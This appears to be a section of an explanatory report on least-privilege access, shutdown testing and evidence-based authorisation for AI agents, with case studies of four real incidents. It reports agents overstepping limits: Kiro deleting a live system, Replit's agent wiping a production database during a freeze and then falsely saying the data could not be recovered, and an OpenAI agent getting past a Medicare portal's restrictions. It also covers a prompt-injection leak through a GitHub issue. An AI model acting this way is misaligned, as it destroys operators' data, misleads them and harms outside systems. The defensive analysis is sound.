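None of this helps if the agent can edit the log. In the agencies' example, a company gives an update agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. This restriction matters more for a clean-up agent than for most, because old logs look much like the files it is supposed to delete.

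### Timing a shutdown

Microsoft's advice to practise shutdowns also covers replacing an agent's credentials and undoing its changes, but it gives no target time. Ana can calculate one from the damage that the company could accept:

maximum time = acceptable loss ÷ rate of damage.

If the clean-up agent can delete five files a second and the company could tolerate losing 500, the agent has to stop within 100 seconds of its first mistake. That includes the time Chen needs to notice the problem and decide what to do. The shortest session that AWS recommends lasts 15 minutes, nine times as long, so waiting for the credentials to expire won't be enough. Ana needs either an explicit denial that affects existing sessions or a slower agent. At one deletion every two seconds, the time limit rises to 1,000 seconds. Even if the credentials then took the full 15 minutes to expire, Chen would have 100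 seconds to notice and react.

She can then measure the real time with a test copy:

1. The copy reads a dummy file every second. It also passes a token to a sub-agent, which does the same.
2. Chen shuts the copy down in the usual way, without help from Ana, and notes the time.
3. Ana finds the last successful read by each agent in the logs and checks whether either can obtain new credentials.
4. She repeats the test outside working hours, when Chen may take longer to respond.

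The copy should already be working when the shutdown begins, because some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts and then rely on the stored answer. A test that only tried to start a new session would miss this fault. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow". In its example, a customer-support agent keeps using one after an attacker compromises a connected component.

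Ana should also practise recovery. If the copy deletes 20 dummy files before it stops, somebody should restore them and record how long that takes. If restoration is fast, the company can accept a larger loss, which gives Chen more time.

### When the safety evidence no longer applies

A shutdown depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes automatically shrinking an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it stops applying, even if the agent hasn't changed or made a mistake.

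The proposal separates two properties of evidence. A test report is valid if it is still acceptable as evidence, and applicable if its conditions match the present situation. At time t, with the system and its surroundings in state Xₜ, the usable evidence is

Eₜ* = {e : e is valid at t, and e applies to Xₜ}.

That evidence supports claims about the agent, and a policy turns the claims into permissions. New evidence can restore or widen the agent's authority, but only up to a fixed ceiling.

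Suppose the clean-up agent made no mistakes in a thousand test deletions in March, when `work/temp/` contained only log files. In June, Ben's programs start saving drafts there too. The March report is still genuine, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent recognises a draft. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent could lose permission to delete files by itself and have to send proposed deletions to Chen until it passes a new test.

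An agent's authority may change while a request is waiting. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has an order approved under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. The system then rejects the old order at the last step and requires a fresh decision. The authority could still change between the last check and the trade, so the reliability of this safeguard depends on the service that carries out the action.

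Shajari tested how the scheme shrinks and restores authority and rejects outdated orders, using controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker. Shajari presents the tests as evidence that the implementation works in one field, and doesn't claim that they show it prevents harm in others.

It is hard to know what the evidence depends on. Somebody has to record that the March test assumed a folder of log files, and a program has to detect the first draft. If either is missing, the agent keeps its authority. The scheme could also stop useful work over a change that makes no practical difference. Ana can get part of the benefit with less work by listing the model version, tools and file types on every test report, and requiring a new approval when any of them changes.

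### What outside bodies ask for

Nearly all the outside guidance on agents' permissions is advice:

| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | Binding law, for high-risk systems only |
| Six national cyber agencies, May 2026 | Least privilege, a registry of agents, regular audits of privilege changes, and protected logs | Advice |
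| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and auditability | Advice |
| OWASP, a software-security organisation | Checks before each tool call, limits on the rate of calls, and detection of attempts to get around the limits | Advice |
| NIST | Work on standards for agents, including identity and authorisation | Advice, with standards still in development |

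The cyber agencies are from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US agency CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance on 1 May. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most companies' plans. The clean-up agent might qualify if its role covers only temporary files. Chen's general assistant probably wouldn't, because it reads contracts and sends emails to the auditors. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations to the guidance again and mentioned live monitoring, logging and ways to halt an agent.

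The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report covers managing agents. The companion extends least privilege to permissions that change as a task develops, and it calls for logs that reveal tampering. Some of its hazards come from OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and say that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

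NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and have suggested different levels of trust for agents' tools depending on how a company uses them. A related US centre is examining how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to agents. A company can use this material to design its controls, but there is no finished NIST standard for agent permissions yet.

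The EU rule is binding but narrow. Article 12 concerns the ability to keep logs and doesn't set an agent's permissions. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that deletes temporary files. The duties for high-risk systems start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

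Advice can still become an obligation if a customer writes it into a contract. A clause requiring the supplier to cut off an agent within two minutes is easier to test than one requiring "least privilege", which leaves plenty of room for argument.

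## What do real failures show about roles and boundaries?

After an agent causes damage, its owner and its critics often argue about whether to blame the agent or the access settings. Ana would learn more by asking what the job needed, what the agent could do, and which limit would have prevented the harm. The answers differ in four cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Kind of failure | How it might look for the clean-up agent | Real case |
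|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | It deletes a backup because its role covers `backups` for no good reason | Amazon's coding agent Kiro, December 2025 |
| Harmful combination of permissions | It can read the payroll and post public reports, and it publishes someone's salary | GitHub's Agentic Workflows, July 2026 |
| Misuse of a permission the task needed | It deletes a colleague's draft from `work/temp/` | Replit's coding agent, July 2025 |
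| Action outside the organisation's own IAM | It looks for advice on the web and breaks into another company's server | An OpenAI research agent, June 2026 |

These cases are public because a customer complained, a journalist investigated, a researcher wanted attention or a government announced a breach, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### An agent with too much access

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about Kiro. AWS engineers let the agent make changes without oversight, and it chose to delete and rebuild a system, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

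Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It says the incident briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions. That service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon coding tool. On its website, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The denial in The Decoder covers only customer-facing AWS services, so an internal system could still have failed.

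The accounts mostly agree about permissions. A copy of the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* adds that Kiro inherited those permissions and so avoided the usual sign-off by several people. The Decoder reports instead that peer review wasn't mandatory until after the incidents.

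Whichever account is correct, a separate role for Kiro without permission to delete the live system would have stopped the deletion. A boundary on the engineer's role could have too, but it would also have restricted the engineer. Amazon says it has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". If this means that a colleague reviews who gets access, it should catch an overly broad role. But it would not stop an agent with properly approved access from making a bad change unless the colleague also reviews the change.

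Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the system, but Gizmodo replies that no person did. The role made the deletion possible and the agent chose it, so "user error" and "AI error" are compatible explanations. This matters when a company decides whether an agent can safely have an engineer's role. Even if engineers with that role almost never delete a live system to fix a fault, the company can't infer much from that about what an agent will do. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need its incident counts to check this.

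### Two useful permissions that leak together

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories. Its Agentic Workflows let a company write plain-language instructions for an agent, which can read and respond to "issues", the bug reports and requests posted on a project. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository.

In July 2026, the security firm Noma Labs showed that a public GitHub issue could make an AI agent leak private files. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes an issue that looked like a routine request but contained instructions for the agent. The agent read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The attacker needed no account at the target organisation, but the attack required the agent to have read access across the organisation's repositories, according to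 *Public GitHub Issue Could Trick GitHub Agentic Workflows Into Leaking Private Repo*.

Permission to read private code lets an agent help the company's programmers, and permission to post public comments lets it answer the company's users. An agent with both permissions can publish the private code, and in this case a stranger could tell it to do so. Someone who approved the two permissions in separate meetings might never have noticed that risk. Parisel's method for finding risky combinations tries to address this problem.

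Press accounts disagree about what kind of fault this is. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as a product flaw, whereas Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured. In The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say that no change to the code can fix it, and the article adds that GitHub had not yet documented the problem. These descriptions can all be true, because GitHub may have no reliable way to stop a language model from following planted instructions, but a customer can stop this leak by changing the agent's access. Customers can still reasonably expect GitHub to warn them about the setting.

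GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, warns of the general danger that an agent under an attacker's influence could put secrets into public issues or comments. It describes running the agent in an isolated container, with a firewall between the agent and the internet and a separate gateway for its tools. Those measures make it harder to steal credentials or send data to an unknown website. But posting comments on GitHub is a normal part of the workflow, so a firewall wouldn't ordinarily block them.

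The same combination had caused a leak more than a year earlier. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) reports that another firm, Invariant Labs, used malicious issues to make a user's agent leak private data through GitHub's MCP integration. It recommends giving an assistant access only to the repositories it needs. That restriction would also have stopped Noma's demonstration, because an agent confined to the public repository would have had no private data to post.

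Some companies will want an agent to use private documents when it answers the public. They could have the agent draft replies for a person to post, but that person has to recognise private text in an otherwise helpful answer. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the agent that reads private files can't pass free text to the agent that posts.

Both firms demonstrated a possible attack, but neither showed that criminals had used it. Companies that sell security products have a reason to publicise such findings, but that matters less here than it would for a survey, because GitHub's customers can test the specific sequence of events themselves.

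### A freeze that changed no permissions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

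Most of this comes from Lemkin's own posts. Some reports also quote the agent's admission that it had acted without authorisation, and Tom's Hardware quotes its claim that it had "panicked". Those statements are poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but Vanlightly reports on his blog that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got it back. The Stack, which is less sympathetic to Lemkin, points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

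Whatever identity the agent used, it could still change the live database during the freeze. The freeze was an instruction, so it depended on the agent following it. Ana would enforce a freeze by adding a rule that explicitly denies all changes to the live database and that only she could remove. The agent then couldn't delete live data even if it misread, forgot or ignored the instruction.

This case is the hardest of the four to classify. An agent that builds an application has to change its database, sometimes by deleting a table and creating a better one. If there is only one database, the agent needs the permission that could destroy it. That permission became excess during the freeze, when the agent didn't need to change anything. If the application has separate databases for development and live use, permission to delete the live one is always excess. *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s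 Live Database*, from the minor news site Geeks Around Globe, lists database separation among Replit's later fixes.

Whether a failure counts as misuse or excess permission therefore depends partly on how the company has arranged its systems. Ana can sometimes turn a misuse problem into an excess-permission problem by giving the agent a copy to work on, and solve it with a role. Copies don't help with every job. The clean-up agent, for example, can practise on dummy files, but eventually it has to delete real ones.

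### A server outside the company's control

The OpenAI agent had the ordinary job of researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got past the portal's restrictions, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

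OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Others doubted that it was a breach in the usual sense. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that the site's code sent visitors to a guest page that required no login. Some of the supposedly internal file names may have been public, and the files written to the server might have been charts that the portal created for every visitor. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was still unclear whether the event counted as a hack.

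The documents that came out two months later weaken this explanation. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, says its model found a vulnerability and describes a test file, which doesn't seem to be a chart. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability. The guest page may well explain why the agent needed no password, but it doesn't make everything the agent did there ordinary browsing. The government hasn't settled the matter publicly. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, citing the Guardian, that the government released neither the report nor its findings.

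The agent held no role at Services Australia, so it was an anonymous visitor, and the portal controlled what such visitors could do. The result would have been the same even if OpenAI had given the agent a role with no permissions on OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI's IAM doesn't control access to the Medicare server. The clean-up agent would be in the same position if Ben gave it a web browser. Ana's policies would still protect the company's buckets, but they wouldn't control which requests another company's server refuses.

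OpenAI could best control the agent through its internet connection. It could have allowed only approved websites, though a researcher limited to such a list may miss the best source. It could also have given the agent stored copies of web pages, which would protect the original servers but wouldn't work for a portal that calculates a new table for each question.

The other option is monitoring, which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described to an Australian parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare notification took 83 days. OpenAI had recorded that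 breach internally by 12 August, and its email of 10 September sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. Faster warnings limit the damage, but an alarm that only notifies people can't undo what the agent has already done to someone else's server.

Services Australia could have applied least privilege to the portal. If the portal's software had been unable to read internal settings or write files outside one temporary folder, an intruder who misused it would have gained less. About a month before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. It recommended scanning software for vulnerabilities and using suitable authentication.

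OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported models hacking into real organisations during safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). After a case in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute began building two safeguards outside role-based access control: tighter network controls and live monitoring that should block malicious agents.

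The law may eventually add another limit. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the OpenAI agent broke no current law and that the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia now plans to require AI companies to report such breaches and to create a regulator that can fine them, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A fine could give a company a reason to restrict its agents' internet access, but it wouldn't block a request.

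### Why roles help least with misuse and outside systems

If a harmful action uses a permission that the agent has but its task doesn't need, Ana can remove that permission and the job still works. This would have been enough in Kiro's case if its job didn't require deleting the live system. When the harm comes from a combination of permissions, she can usually remove one of them or give it to a different agent.

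If an agent's job requires a permission that can cause harm, every role that lets it finish the job also allows that harm. Narrowing permissions helps only until the agent has the smallest set it needs. A database can let an agent change rows but not delete whole tables, but an agent that redesigns tables needs both permissions. Limiting permissions to a single task may come closer to preventing the harm, provided someone can specify the right action in advance. Michael Scott of Immuta suggests in Help Net Security that buyers ask security vendors what happens when an authorised agent requests data its task doesn't need, and whether the product blocks the request or only reports it afterwards. This is a good test for excess access, but it doesn't help when the agent misuses data it needs.

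When the server belongs to another organisation, h isn't in G, because G lists only permissions that the company's own IAM controls. Ana never granted h, so she can't remove it.

Other limits would also have had very different effects in the four cases:

| Limit | Kiro | GitHub | Replit | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower role for the agent | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have helped only with a separate live database or a role that changed with the freeze | No effect if applied by OpenAI |
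| Human approval of each change or post | Probably would have stopped it | Depends on whether the approver noticed the private text | Probably would have stopped it | Doubtful, because the agent's job was only to look things up |
| A list of permitted websites | No effect | No effect | No effect | Would have stopped it if the portal wasn't listed |
| A way to undo the action | Could have shortened the outage | No effect once someone had copied the text | Worked | No effect on what the agent had read |

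The control in the approval row depends on the reviewer paying attention, which is less likely when requests are frequent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval points particularly for higher-risk activities, which would limit the number of requests.

Being able to undo an action is most useful where a role can't separate good uses of a permission from bad ones. If Lemkin had been unable to restore his database, the agent's mistake would have done far more damage with the same permissions. Ana could keep the files her clean-up agent deletes for 30 days somewhere the agent can't reach. This would have saved the colleague's draft, which no role could do without also stopping the clean-up.

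### What surveys say about control of agents

Four cases can't show how many companies have similar weaknesses. One survey gives some figures. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* reports that JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US:

- In 83% of organisations, non-human identities outnumbered employees.
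- Only 21% had controls in place to govern those identities.
- A quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, compared with 40% six months earlier.

The article, written by a JumpCloud executive, advises companies that resell IT services to offer customers more help managing agents. JumpCloud therefore benefits if readers find the survey results alarming. That doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to look closely at what the survey measured.

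"Non-human identities" include much more than AI agents. A nightly backup program has one, and a printer may too. A company with thousands of badly managed service accounts might manage its few agents carefully, or have no agents at all. The 21% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of organisations that control their agents. It also depends on what each respondent counted as "controls", which could range from a spreadsheet to a complete registry with quarterly reviews.

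The main problem with the 21% figure is that the article doesn't explain how JumpCloud found the respondents. If JumpCloud had picked 800 organisations at random, the 95% margin of error would be only about 3 percentage points either way. But if many respondents came from a list of people interested in identity software, they might have worse controls than average, or be more aware of the faults in them, and a bigger sample from the same list would have the same bias.

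The fall in human review, from 40% to 25%, is too large to be chance if both surveys had random samples of about this size. Companies may have removed approval steps, the second survey may have reached different people, or more companies may have started using agents and not yet set up reviews. Following the same companies over time would help separate these explanations.

Even an accurate survey of controls wouldn't show how often agents cause harm, or how much harm the controls prevent. Companies with good logs may report more incidents because they notice more of them. Scott predicts that at least two major enterprises outside the AI sector will have a critical AI-related incident within 18 months, but he doesn't define "critical", so people could disagree about whether he was right.

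A more informative study would choose companies at random, list the agents they run, and send harmless test requests like the ones Ana sends from her test copy. It could count how many agents were able to delete a dummy backup, or to read a private file and post it publicly. This would measure permissions directly instead of relying on an IT manager's opinion.
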